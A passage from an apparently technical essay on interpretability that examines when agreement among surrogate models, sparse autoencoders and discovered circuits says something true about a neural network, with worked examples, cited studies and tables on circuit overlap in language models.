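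With a fixed ceiling on the mismatch, enlarging a family of surrogates never reduces the number of good ones. But if the ceiling is set relative to the best surrogate's mismatch, enlarging the family may lower the ceiling and exclude some surrogates that qualified before. This may be why Laberge and colleagues' simplest family lost agreement fastest, which surprised them. They suspect that this family fitted worst, so allowing the same excess error let in worse models.

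### Reporting where each claim breaks

Instead of choosing one ε, a researcher could do for every claim what an auditor might do for a claim with one odd exception, and report the mismatch of the best surrogate that contradicts it:

$$\varepsilon^*(\text{claim}) = \min\{\, d(h, g) : h \in H,\ \text{claim is false of } h \,\}$$

This breaking point is the largest tolerance that the claim survives. For a linear surrogate and a claim that a·w is greater than c, the range formula gives it directly, as an excess error of (a·w* − c)²/(aᵀA⁻¹a). In the correlated example, the results are:

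| Claim | Excess error at which it breaks | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ has at least as much weight as x₂ | anything above 0 | 0% |
| x₁ has a positive weight | 0.19 | 5% |
| The weights sum to more than 1 | 0.95 | 25% |
| The weights sum to more than 0 | 3.8 | 100% |

A reader who accepts a 2% mismatch and one who accepts 10% can both use this table. The last row is also a natural reference point because a surrogate that always outputs zero has an error of 3.8. The last claim holds for every surrogate with a lower error than that.

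The closest recent example is Donnelly and colleagues' analysis of the risk score that banks buy. They gradually raised the error threshold, plotted the least that any good tree could rely on the score, and found that reliance was no longer guaranteed at 32% error. Because the data leave out features such as income, they treated the threshold as an assumption about how inaccurate the true rule could look on the recorded features alone, with the missing ones held fixed. A missing feature could then replace the score if it led to rules that were right 68% of the time without it. They concluded that the score's importance wouldn't survive a moderate amount of missing information, although an analyst with a small fixed ε would have called it indispensable. Setting the threshold this way comes closer to tracking the truth than using an elbow, because a reader can argue about whether the assumption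 is realistic.

Existing tools could produce such figures more widely. Fisher and colleagues' method gives bounds on reliance for every ε at once. Arslan and colleagues' algorithm lists trees in order of a size-penalised score, and the score of the first tree that contradicts a claim is that claim's breaking point. When nobody can list the whole family, as with circuits, one can search directly for the most faithful surrogate that contradicts the claim. The tolerance needed to admit the surrogate found is an upper limit on the breaking point, and a better search may lower that limit.

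Looking up a claim's breaking point means choosing ε after seeing the data, and a statistical guarantee for one ε chosen in advance may not hold for that choice. For the regression models it studies, *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) constructs outer sets that, with a chosen level of confidence, contain all the truly good models at every ε simultaneously. The paper uses these sets to bound the number of good models, but an analyst could also use them to search for the largest ε at which a claim holds, and the guarantee would still apply.

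A claim's breaking point means little unless the report also states the error measure, the inputs tested and the surrogate family. For example, if the auditor allows each surrogate to use only one input variable, the claim "the network uses at most one input variable" holds for every surrogate at any tolerance, even when the network computes x₁ + x₂ and the claim is false.

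## When agreement among surrogates says something about the network

A claim that is true of all the good surrogates must also be true of the network if the network itself belongs to the surrogate family. If it doesn't, it matters whether matching the network's outputs requires a surrogate to match the property in question too.

### When the network belongs to the family

If the network g belongs to the surrogate class H, it also belongs to the Rashomon set R(ε) at every tolerance ε, because its mismatch with itself is zero. Any claim that is true of every member of R(ε) is then true of g. This holds even if the test inputs are badly chosen, because the network matches itself on all inputs. But the claim has to be true across the whole Rashomon set, since a sample could leave out every surrogate that behaves like the network.

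The auditor in the loan example can meet this condition. Trees with up to two questions can compute every function of two yes/no inputs, including the network's. Four of these functions match the records: approve if married, approve if filing jointly, approve if both, and approve if either. In all four, changing an answer from no to yes never turns an approval into a refusal. The same must be true of the network, even though the auditor has no record of anyone who gave one yes and one no.

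Covering every function gets much harder with larger networks. With 20 yes/no inputs, some functions need trees with about a million endpoints. If the family does contain every function, the surrogates that match the network on the tested inputs can give any output on the rest, so they share little beyond the test results.

The guarantee is also limited to claims about what the network computes. "The tree splits on income first" is a claim about the tree's form, and another tree may compute the same function but split on a different feature first. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about models fitted to data. Individual weights in a neural network usually correspond to nothing in the world, so the paper draws conclusions only from the function that the whole model computes.

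If a family of circuits includes every subgraph, it includes the full network, so the guarantee applies. But we learn nothing new about the network from finding that every good circuit contains a given edge, because the full network contains every edge by definition. A size limit allows more interesting shared claims, such as that no good circuit contains a given edge, but it also excludes the full network from the family, so the guarantee no longer applies.

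### When the network lies outside the family

A deep network almost never computes exactly the same function as a short tree. If even the best surrogate in a family differs from the network, the network isn't in that family, which statisticians call misspecification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures how serious the misspecification is by the best surrogate's error, or residual risk.

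Suppose a lender's network rejects everyone from one small town, who make up 0.5% of applicants, and otherwise decides by income and debt. The auditor accepts trees with at most three questions and a mismatch of up to 5%. If a tree needs all three questions for income and debt to get within 5%, no acceptable tree includes a question about the town. All acceptable surrogates then agree that where applicants live makes no difference, even though it does in the network.

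Every shared claim is still true of the best surrogate, because that surrogate is in the Rashomon set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that once a researcher has fixed the questions, the family and the error measure, which surrogate is best is an objective fact about the network. So it is a fact about this network that its best-matching three-question tree ignores the town. That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict most of the lender's decisions, but it would mislead a regulator who suspects the lender of discriminating by address.

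Statisticians who use Rashomon sets to learn about the process behind their data handle the same obstacle by making assumptions. Donnelly and colleagues prove a guarantee for data with missing features, but it assumes that the true rule, with those features held at any fixed values, is in the model class. The equivalent assumption for surrogates would be that the network is in the surrogate family, which is rarely true when the family consists of short trees.

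Fisher and colleagues assumed less about COMPAS, only that some good model relied on a given group of variables as much as COMPAS does. That model can be different for each group. Scrambling race and sex multiplied the loss of every good model by at most 1.56, while scrambling age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by at least 1.77. If their assumption is correct, both limits hold for COMPAS too. But the second factor was no higher than 3.61 for any model in their class, good or bad, because the class excludes functions that vary too sharply. If the true factor for COMPAS were 5, the assumption would be false, and Fisher and colleagues warn that their range may be too low for this reason.

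A researcher who can run the network can check such an assumption by scrambling the inputs, but this measures the network's reliance directly, so the surrogates are unnecessary. The assumption matters for systems that outsiders can't run, like COMPAS, and for properties that are hard to measure on the network itself. In these cases, the researcher needs another argument for the assumption, such as evidence that the same surrogate family got the property right for similar networks where it could be measured.

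### When matching the outputs is enough

For some properties, a surrogate that closely matches the network's outputs can't be far wrong. Let P(h) be a number that describes h, such as its average output, and suppose that P changes by at most L times the mismatch:

$$|P(h) - P(g)| \le L \cdot d(h, g)$$

If a surrogate h is within ε of the network g, then P(g) is within Lε of P(h), whether or not g belongs to the surrogate family. So one surrogate is enough to bound P(g). Any two such surrogates must agree on P to within 2Lε, since each is within Lε of the network's value, so their agreement is not further evidence for the bound.

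The average output has this property. If d is the average absolute difference between the outputs, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}[g(x)]\big| \le \mathbb{E}\,|h(x) - g(x)| = d(h, g)$$

so L = 1. For yes/no outputs, d is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree agreed with its network on 94.1% of patients, so the shares of patients that the two classify as ill can differ by at most 5.9 percentage points.

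Additional surrogates can narrow the range for the network, but only if they disagree. The network's value has to be within Lε of every good surrogate's value, so

$$\max_h P(h) - L\varepsilon \;\le\; P(g) \;\le\; \min_h P(h) + L\varepsilon$$

Suppose two surrogates each disagree with the network on at most 3% of applicants. If both approve 62% of applicants, the network approves between 59% and 65%. If one approves 60% and the other 64%, the network approves between 61% and 63%.

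L gets larger as claims get more specific. For the average output in a group that makes up a share p of the inputs, L is 1/p, because all the mismatch might fall in that group. For a group containing a tenth of the heart patients, the limit of 5.9 points becomes 59 points, which is nearly useless. For the small town in the lending example, L is 200.

Freiesleben and colleagues use a related condition for models of the world. They require any property that scientists read off a model to be a continuous function of the model, so that a nearly optimal model gives a nearly correct answer. In their example, a neural network predicts students' maths grades, and they compute the average prediction for each grade in Portuguese. Their confidence bands are narrow for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few students. But continuity alone doesn't provide a value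 for L, so it doesn't determine how close a model has to be. The bands also rely on the assumption that the learning algorithm is right on average, which they call "strong and unfortunately not testable".

For the Rashomon Importance Distribution, Donnelly and colleagues assume a link between losses and reliance on features, but they don't specify a rate either. Their assumption also compares only losses, and two models with equal losses on the data can still make different predictions. Mismatch with a network is more informative, because a surrogate with zero mismatch has the same outputs as the network on every tested input.

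### When matching the outputs isn't enough

A close match doesn't determine the slope at a single point, meaning how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. Suppose that for inputs between 0 and 1 a network computes

$$g(x) = x - 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

Let the surrogates be straight lines, let the mismatch be the largest difference at any input, and let ε be 0.02. The line h(x) = x is never off by more than 0.01, so it qualifies. All qualifying lines have slopes between about 0.98 and 1.02, so they agree that a tiny increase from x = 0 raises the output. But the network's slope at 0 is 1 − 0.01 × 1000 = −9, so the increase lowers the output. A faster ripple of the same height would make the network's slope steeper while h(x) = x stayed within 0.01 of the network, so no value of L works for the slope.

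Something similar happens in real networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers constructed inputs that left a network's output the same but changed its attribution map arbitrarily. Many attribution methods for images rely on slopes of this kind.

One solution is to make a claim about a larger change. If the surrogate's output is within ε of the network's at every input, then the changes in their outputs between x = 0 and x = 1 differ by at most 2ε. In the example, the output of h(x) = x rises by 1 and the network's rises by about 0.99.

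Another is to measure the mismatch on more inputs. Trees A and B have zero mismatch on the loan records, but their SHAP values for marital status differ by 0.5, so no value of L works there either. Suppose instead that the mismatch is the largest difference in output over every combination of answers that SHAP uses, including married people who file separately. A SHAP value is an average of differences between two outputs, each off by at most ε, so L is 2. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using such artificial inputs to learn about the world when the inputs are unrealistic, but accept them for auditing a model.

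### What disagreement proves

If two surrogates pass the same faithfulness test but a claim is true of only one of them, then passing the test doesn't imply the claim. This holds whether or not the network belongs to the family. The claim may still be true of the network, but showing that requires a different test.

A faithfulness test settles a claim about the network only if it rules out every function that lacks the property, including functions outside the surrogate family. Agreement among surrogates shows only that the test rules out the family members that lack the property. The network that refuses one town is outside the family, and the test can't rule it out because the network matches itself perfectly.

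The five networks in the toy experiment by Laberge and colleagues differed on whether x₁ or x₂ matters more, so low error doesn't settle that question. For the same input, all five predicted an output below 10.1 (between 9.05 and 10.05), but the true value was about 10.36.

### Agreement as evidence

Someone who trusts agreement can reply that it can be evidence without being proof. Suppose a tree, a linear model and a rule list all indicate that a lender's network penalises part-time work, and each had an 80% chance of indicating this if it is true of the network and 20% if it isn't. If the claim starts at 50% and the surrogates' errors are independent, the three results multiply the odds by 4³ = 64 and raise the probability to 98%. On this view, variety matters because surrogates with different weaknesses, such as a tree and a linear model, are less likely to make the same mistake.

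The surrogates' errors must be independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, as in Harris's calculation for scientific models. Independence is doubtful for surrogates of one network, since researchers usually fit them all to its outputs on the same inputs.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that something the surrogates have in common makes all of them indicate the claim, whether or not it is true, and that otherwise their errors are independent. The probability that k surrogates all indicate it is then

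$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8^k \ \text{ if it is true}, \qquad 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^k \ \text{ if it is false}$$

Agreement among three surrogates now raises the claim's probability to 84% instead of 98%, and agreement among ten raises it to only 66%. Ten independent surrogates would all detect a true claim only about 11% of the time, so when all ten agree, a common cause becomes a likely explanation.

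*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a different Bayesian method, which assigns a prior probability to each allowed explanation and updates it as results come in. If the network is outside the family, this method can produce false certainty. In the small-town example, the probability would eventually concentrate on the best three-question trees, and the auditor would become almost certain that the town makes no difference. To get a probability for a claim about the network, the auditor must also assign some probability to the network being unlike every surrogate in the family.

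Some evidence suggests that agreement is informative in practice. Wang and colleagues found that the agreement of SHAP rankings correlated strongly with their accuracy, and the correlation for LIME rankings was nearly as strong, at 0.70. Agreement among the models' predictions barely correlated with the accuracy of the rankings (0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME). Wang and colleagues conclude that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct explanation but that low agreement is a clear warning.

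Their models were fitted to data, but researchers could run a similar experiment with surrogates. They could build many networks whose properties they know, fit several kinds of surrogate to each, and count how often the surrogates agree on true claims and on false ones. These frequencies would include the effect of shared errors, so nobody would have to assume that the surrogates err independently. However, the frequencies would apply only to networks similar to the ones in the experiment.

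## Agreement produced by assumptions the surrogates share

Surrogates may agree about a network because of the network itself or because of assumptions they share. They usually have the same form and the same limit on size, and the researcher has usually fitted them with one search procedure, one objective and one set of inputs. Any of these can make all the surrogates agree on something false.

### The form of the surrogate

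Suppose a network computes

$$g(x) = x_1 + 0.2\,x_1x_2$$

where the inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term has variance 1 and the second 0.04, and they are uncorrelated, so the output's variance is 1.04. The best linear surrogate is x₁ alone, which explains 1/1.04, or 96%, of that variance.

In a linear surrogate, the slope for x₁ is a single number, so in every linear surrogate the effect of x₁ doesn't depend on x₂. In the network, the slope is 1 + 0.2x₂, which runs from 0.6 when x₂ is −2 to 1.4 when x₂ is 2. If x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ their age, extra income counts more than twice as much for the oldest applicants as for the youngest.

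More inputs or a lower tolerance won't reveal the mistake, because no linear function has a slope that varies. A quick test for such a claim is whether it also holds for surrogates that match the network badly. The function −5x₁ + 3x₂ is a poor surrogate, but its slope for x₁ is constant too. But "x₁ raises the output" is false of that function and true of all the good surrogates, so that claim does depend on the network.

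Adding a product term gives surrogates of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂. With a tolerance of 5% of the output's variance, w₁₂ can be anything from −0.03 to 0.43, so good surrogates differ in whether they include an interaction between the two inputs. If the tolerance is below 3.8%, they all have a positive interaction. At 5%, the faithfulness test doesn't settle whether the inputs interact, but linear surrogates all wrongly exclude an interaction because they have no product term.

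Form also matters for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are surrogates for a network's internal activity. Researchers train an SAE to rewrite the activity of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope each dictionary entry, called a latent, corresponds to a concept the network uses, such as "country". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, warns that such a surrogate may contain features and circuits that the original network lacks.

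*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE's rule for activating latents limits which concepts it can find. In two popular designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network uses medium activity along some direction for one concept and high activity for another. No single ReLU or JumpReLU latent can respond to the first concept alone, because the second is on the same side of the boundary. The two designs could therefore agree in missing the first concept. A third design, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents. It can separate some concepts that the other two can't, but it does badly when concepts differ in how many dimensions they need.

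### Limits on size

SAEs also have a limit on how many latents may be active for an average input. If the limit is too low, the SAE can reduce its error by blending features that often occur together. Suppose two perpendicular features, each of strength 1, occur together on 60% of inputs and each occurs alone on 20%, and the SAE has two latents but may use only one per input. If its latents match the true features, it misses one feature whenever both occur, and its average squared error is 0.6. If it replaces the second feature with an equal blend of the two, it errs only when the second occurs alone, and the average error falls to 0.1.

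Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this effect in artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With a limit of five, the trained SAE learned blends and had an error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. They also proved that when the limit is too low, the true features aren't even a local optimum. In a smaller experiment, where two features were active on average and the limit was 1.8, they started training at the true features, and training moved away from them. Training from many random starting points won't help, because the objective pushes every run away from the true features.

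They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low a limit. They suggest looking for the limit at which the average similarity between latents is lowest, because latents that blend the same features point in similar directions. In their artificial data, this was the correct limit.

### The search procedure

Even if the family contains a correct surrogate, the search may repeatedly fail to find it. In another experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the same kind of data and moved each one's limit to the correct value of 11 during training. The SAE that started with a limit of 20 ended with the right features, but the one that started with a limit of 2 still had many wrong features at the end.

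The circuit that a search finds can depend on the order in which it tests edges. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, works backwards from the network's output and removes each edge that has little effect on that output. Within a layer, it goes through the attention heads in order of index number, which is arbitrary. Since the algorithm is largely deterministic, repeated runs on the same examples give practically the same circuit. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of the heads on the John-and-Mary task, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them and 608 appeared in at least one. Much of the agreement between runs with the default order therefore came from using the same order each time.

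*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something living. It repeated the search with three random seeds and different subsets of examples, and any two of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1 (shared edges divided by all edges in either). The paper offers this as evidence of robustness, but a bias in its circuit-finding method would affect all three runs. In a stronger test, removing the 20 top-ranked edges did more damage than removing any of 100 random sets of 20 other edges, but those sets came from edges that the same method had ranked between 21st and 200th.

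### The training objective

Edge Pruning, another circuit-finding method, normally looks for a small circuit that reproduces the network's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues compared this objective with one that rewards only the right answer to the task. They ran each version with several random seeds on the John-and-Mary task and on a task that involves completing Python function documentation.

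| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | All next-word probabilities | 0.34 | 499 | 97.0% |
| John and Mary | Right answer only | 0.06 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Python documentation | All next-word probabilities | 0.34 | 3,428 | 88.3% |
| Python documentation | Right answer only | 0.11 | 1,749 | 99.8% |

Chen and colleagues suspect that the first objective produces the agreement by making the method keep edges that help to reproduce the network's overall output but have little to do with the task. For example, a circuit can pick "Mary" over "John" without reproducing the probability the network assigns to "the".

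Alternatively, matching all the probabilities may just be a stricter test. A circuit that reproduces them exactly must also give the network's answers, but not the other way round, so fewer circuits pass and they share at least as much. Circuit size doesn't explain the difference, since random circuits as large as those in the table would have an overlap of about 0.01 on the first task and 0.05 on the second.

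But the Python results don't fit this explanation well. The circuits trained to match all the probabilities gave the right answer only 88% of the time, less often than the circuits given the supposedly easier test. When matches are imperfect, passing either test doesn't guarantee passing the other. The 0.34 also comes only from random restarts. Chen and colleagues couldn't directly add their penalty for reusing edges to Edge Pruning, and a search that discouraged reuse might have found less overlap.

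One could settle this by measuring how well the circuits trained only on the right answer match all the probabilities. If they match badly, the stricter test rules them out. If they match well, the first objective merely steered the search away from them. Even if they match badly, the extra shared edges would support a claim about how the network produces its whole output, not about how it chooses between the two names.

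### The inputs

All the surrogates may also have passed a test on the same unrepresentative inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) built simplified versions of language models, for example by compressing the vectors that attention heads compare. The simplified models behaved much like the originals on inputs similar to the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, such as code in programming languages absent from that data, they matched the originals less closely and often performed worse. Someone who studied only the simplified models would underestimate how well the originals generalise.

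A narrow family of surrogates can hide the fact that the test inputs don't determine an interaction. If x₂ is zero in every test input, the network x₁ + 0.2x₁x₂ outputs x₁, and the linear surrogate x₁ matches it perfectly. If the family includes a product term w₁₂x₁x₂, every value of w₁₂ also matches perfectly, and the surrogates' disagreement shows that the inputs don't determine the interaction. Linear surrogates can't reveal this because they all omit the product term.

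### Running the pipeline on random networks

One check is to run the whole pipeline on copies of the network with random weights, which can't have learned the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. If B is the number of random copies, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

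With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. In BERT, an early language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer much better than chance. But the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

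SAEs have similar trouble with random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and had another language model describe the latents. In many settings, the descriptions predicted when the latents were active about as well as they did for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained models but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for how well researchers could use them to edit the network's knowledge. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

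The result can also depend on the form of the explanation. Sutter and colleagues could match random language models to an algorithm for the John-and-Mary task only because the alignment maps were flexible. With linear maps, only the fully trained network came close to a perfect match. The check with random models therefore undermines the results from flexible maps but not those from linear ones.

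A pipeline that finds structure in a random network hasn't necessarily made a mistake, however, because the network can still carry information from its input. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes that predicted the coordinates of places from their names explained about 45% of the variance using only the model's initial word vectors, and still explained about 38% after those vectors had passed through random layers. The information was real, but it came from the word vectors rather than the random layers. Heap and colleagues likewise suggest that SAEs may correctly describe structure that random networks preserve from their inputs. They add that average scores hide a difference between trained and random networks. In later layers of trained networks, latents respond to a wider range of words, while in random networks most still respond to only one or a few.

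The check can also miss false agreement. The linear surrogate's 96% fit might be higher than for every random network, so the result would pass. But linear surrogates would also have implied "no interaction" for every random network, so the check should compare claims as well as scores. Even then, it would miss some biases. An SAE with too low a limit blends features that tend to occur together in the trained network. A random network without those features would give different blends, so the comparison wouldn't show that the trained network's blends are wrong.

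### Searching for a surrogate that disagrees

Another check is to look for a good surrogate that contradicts the claim. When Chen and colleagues ran one circuit-finding method 20 times from random starting points on the John-and-Mary task, 20 edges appeared in every circuit. When they penalised reusing edges from earlier circuits, the number fell to 11, and average accuracy stayed above 99%. The number of shared edges fell from 39 to 18 on the Python task but stayed at 17 on one test of grammatical agreement. To test whether an edge is indispensable, a researcher can forbid it and search again.

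A search for a surrogate that disagrees may fail because it wasn't good enough or because the family contains no such surrogate. No search through linear functions will find one with an interaction. Even an exhaustive search has this limit. Méloux and colleagues found their four matching XOR formulas by testing all 56 that use up to three levels of AND, OR and NOT. That list is complete only if the network's neurons act as these kinds of logic gates.

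### Planting a known mechanism

Researchers can test a method more directly on data or networks whose mechanism they built themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on it, each with the correct number of latents and the correct limit. When all the features were equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

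When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%. All four mostly found the most common features, because the objective penalises the average error and leaving out a rare feature barely increases it. The most common features could be active on about one input in 16, and the rarest on one in 300,000.

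A better fit doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation either. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on larger and more realistic artificial data. They found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents more flexibly, reconstructed the data better without learning the true features.

In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the activity was a sum of a few directions, which is what SAEs assume about real networks. A method that fails under such favourable conditions has a serious problem, but one that succeeds may still fail on a network that stores information differently. Researchers also have to plant the mechanism itself. Training a network to compute XOR determines what it computes but not how, as the four matching formulas show. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using networks with a known circuit built in by hand. They score a method by how closely it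 recovers that circuit, but Chen and colleagues object that this assumes there is only one correct circuit to find.

### Comparing different families

A researcher can also check whether surrogates of different kinds agree. In the test with equally common features, this would have revealed a problem, because TopK gave a very different answer from the other three. TopK was right, however, so a majority vote would have rejected the correct answer. When the frequencies varied, all four types left out the rarest features, so comparing them would not have revealed the omission.

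Surrogates that look quite different can still share the relevant assumption, just as climate models from different centres can contain the same approximate formula. Suppose a researcher doubts the linear surrogate of x₁ + 0.2x₁x₂ and tries a sum of two curves, one for each input. This family is much more flexible, but the best curve for x₁ is the straight line x₁ and the best curve for x₂ is flat, which gives the same surrogate again. A two-question decision tree may fit worse overall, but it can make the effect of x₁ depend on x₂. The tree is therefore more useful for checking whether that effect depends on x₂, because the sum of curves could not have contradicted the linear surrogate on this point.

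## Whether circuits found in language models share a common core

Nobody can list all the good circuits for a language model, so nobody can say exactly what they share. But three studies from 2026 each collected many circuits, or groups of neurons, for a single behaviour and counted the overlap. One found very little in common, another found a large core that works by itself, and the third found that the overlap depends on the question the model is answering. The studies used different search methods and different definitions of a common core.

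### Eleven edges out of 7,382

Chen and colleagues built 20 circuits for the John-and-Mary task with the penalty for reusing edges. Only 11 of the 7,382 edges used by at least one circuit appear in all 20. The circuits average about 930 edges, and even the least accurate one picked the right name 98.8% of the time. The number of shared edges was already down to 11 after the first 16 circuits, and the last four didn't reduce it.

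The overlap, which Chen and colleagues describe as negligible, is small but not a coincidence, because 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. With every edge except the 11 shared ones set to zero, the model still outputs the right name more than 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then searched the subsets of these 11 edges for the smallest that still works, and found a three-edge circuit that is right 86.7% of the time. The edges form a single chain from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head near the end of the network, and then to the output.

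The chain suggests how such a small circuit could succeed. The circuit leaves out the inputs that normally determine which earlier words the head reads. With those inputs set to zero, the head reads all the earlier words equally. The wrong name appears twice in each sentence and the right name once, so if the head lowers the score of every name it reads, it lowers the wrong name's score about twice as much. This explanation is untested, but if it is correct, the three edges merely count names, and the full network may do something more sophisticated.

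The small circuits depend heavily on these three edges. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about what guessing would give. When they forbade all three edges from the start, the search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But removing the edges from the full network gave a different picture:

| Edges removed from the full network | Accuracy |
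|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Guessing between two names would be right half the time, so a network that lacks two of the edges must usually rank the wrong name higher. Cutting any one edge breaks the chain, so the network can apparently compensate for one missing edge but not two.

### What a single ablation can refute

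The second row of the table illustrates a shortcut. Let G be the full network, and suppose the surrogate family contains all its subgraphs. Someone claims that every faithful subgraph contains the edge e. The network without e, written G∖{e}, is itself a subgraph that doesn't contain e. If it is faithful, the claim is false:

$$d(G\setminus\{e\},\ G) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some member of } R(\varepsilon) \text{ does not contain } e$$

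One ablation can therefore refute the claim without a search for circuits. All 20 of Chen and colleagues' circuits contain the three edges, but three ablations show that none of these edges is in every faithful subgraph. This assumes that a subgraph is faithful if it matches the network's choice of name on 99.8% of sentences. Under a stricter measure, such as the KL divergence between the subgraph's and the network's probabilities, the same ablations might not refute the claim. In general, the claim's breaking point is at most the mismatch of G∖{e}.

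The test also works for "or" claims. If the network still works after both e₁ and e₂ are removed, then not every faithful subgraph contains e₁ or e₂. Every double ablation in the table did severe damage, so these data don't refute the claim that every faithful subgraph contains at least two of the three edges.

If the full network G fails without an edge e, a smaller subgraph without e might still succeed, because adding edges can make a subgraph less faithful. Chen and colleagues' small circuits are right 52% of the time without the three edges, but the whole network without those edges, which contains all of these reduced circuits, is right only 31% of the time. If adding edges could never make a subgraph less faithful, the failure of G∖{e} would mean that every subgraph without e also fails, since G∖{e} contains them all. Every faithful subgraph would then have to include e, and testing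 GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges one at a time would give the exact common core.

### Circuits with a size limit

Researchers usually want small circuits. If the family includes only subgraphs with at most 1,000 edges, then G∖{e}, the full network without edge e, is far too large to belong to it. Every faithful circuit in the family may then contain e even though the network works perfectly without it.

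Suppose information can reach the output either over one direct edge or by a detour of ten edges. Without a size limit, the detour alone is a faithful circuit, so not every faithful circuit contains the direct edge. With a limit of five edges, the detour is too long, so every faithful circuit contains the direct edge. But this means only that no circuit of five edges or fewer is faithful without that edge. Deleting it from the network would not stop the behaviour, because information could still reach the output by the detour.

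Lowering the size limit can only remove circuits from the set, so the common core stays the same or grows, as long as at least one faithful circuit remains. Any report of a core should therefore state the limit. To refute a claim that every small faithful circuit contains a particular edge, a researcher has to find one that lacks it, which usually means forbidding the edge and searching again.

When Chen and colleagues forbade just one of the three edges, whichever it was, they still found good small circuits. Forbidding all three ruled out accurate circuits for the whole task, so they split the sentences into two halves by whether the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary … John") or second ("Mary and John … John"). For each half, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges and less than 3.5% of all edges. So small circuits seem to need any of the three edges only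 if they have to handle both orders.

### Strict and majority cores

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for a common core without trying to make the circuits differ. In its task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten other random words, and then the first five again, and it should copy the target next. In four conditions, the words came from different frequency ranges, from rarer to very common, and a fifth condition mixed all four ranges. The study ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, producing 75 circuits.

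The edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions form a strict core. In larger models, it is a smaller part of the circuits and works less well by itself:

| Model | Circuit edges present in all five conditions | Circuit accuracy that these edges recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 50.7% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 36.4% | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 38.9% | 44.7% |
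| Pythia-1.4B | 27.2% | 13.7% |

A majority core consists of the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. It recovers at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest, which does the task too poorly to give a reliable figure.

Such a large difference between the two rules can arise even if the conditions share the same mechanism. Suppose that each run of ACDC independently includes each useful edge 90% of the time. On average, the strict core, which requires an edge to appear in all five runs, would include 59% of the useful edges (0.9⁵), while the majority core, which requires three, would include 99%. With 20 runs, the strict core would include only 12%, so the sizes of strict cores aren't comparable between studies that collected different numbers of circuits.

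ACDC can leave out useful edges because it applies the single-ablation test to one edge after another, each time on what is left of the network. In the two-pathway network, if it tests node A's edge first, it removes that edge because B still produces the right output, and then it has to keep B's edge. If it tests B's edge first, it keeps A's instead. When many edges are nearly equivalent, small differences in the input words can determine which ones remain. Of the edges that appeared in only one condition, 1–2% appeared in all three runs, compared with 57–82% of the edges in the strict core.

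Unanimity and majority rule can both leave out too many edges for a circuit to work, though these results may seem to favour majority rule. Suppose a network copies a word in two stages. The first stage needs edge s, and the second needs any two of the edges p, q and r. Five runs might find {s, p, q}, {s, p, r}, {s, q, r}, {s, p, q} and {s, p, r}. The strict core is {s}, which doesn't work, and the majority core is {s, p, q, r}, which does. If the second stage instead needs only one of p, q and r, the runs might find {s, p}, {s, q}, {s, r}, {s, p} and {s, q}. None of p, q and r appears in a majority of runs, so both cores are {s} and both fail.

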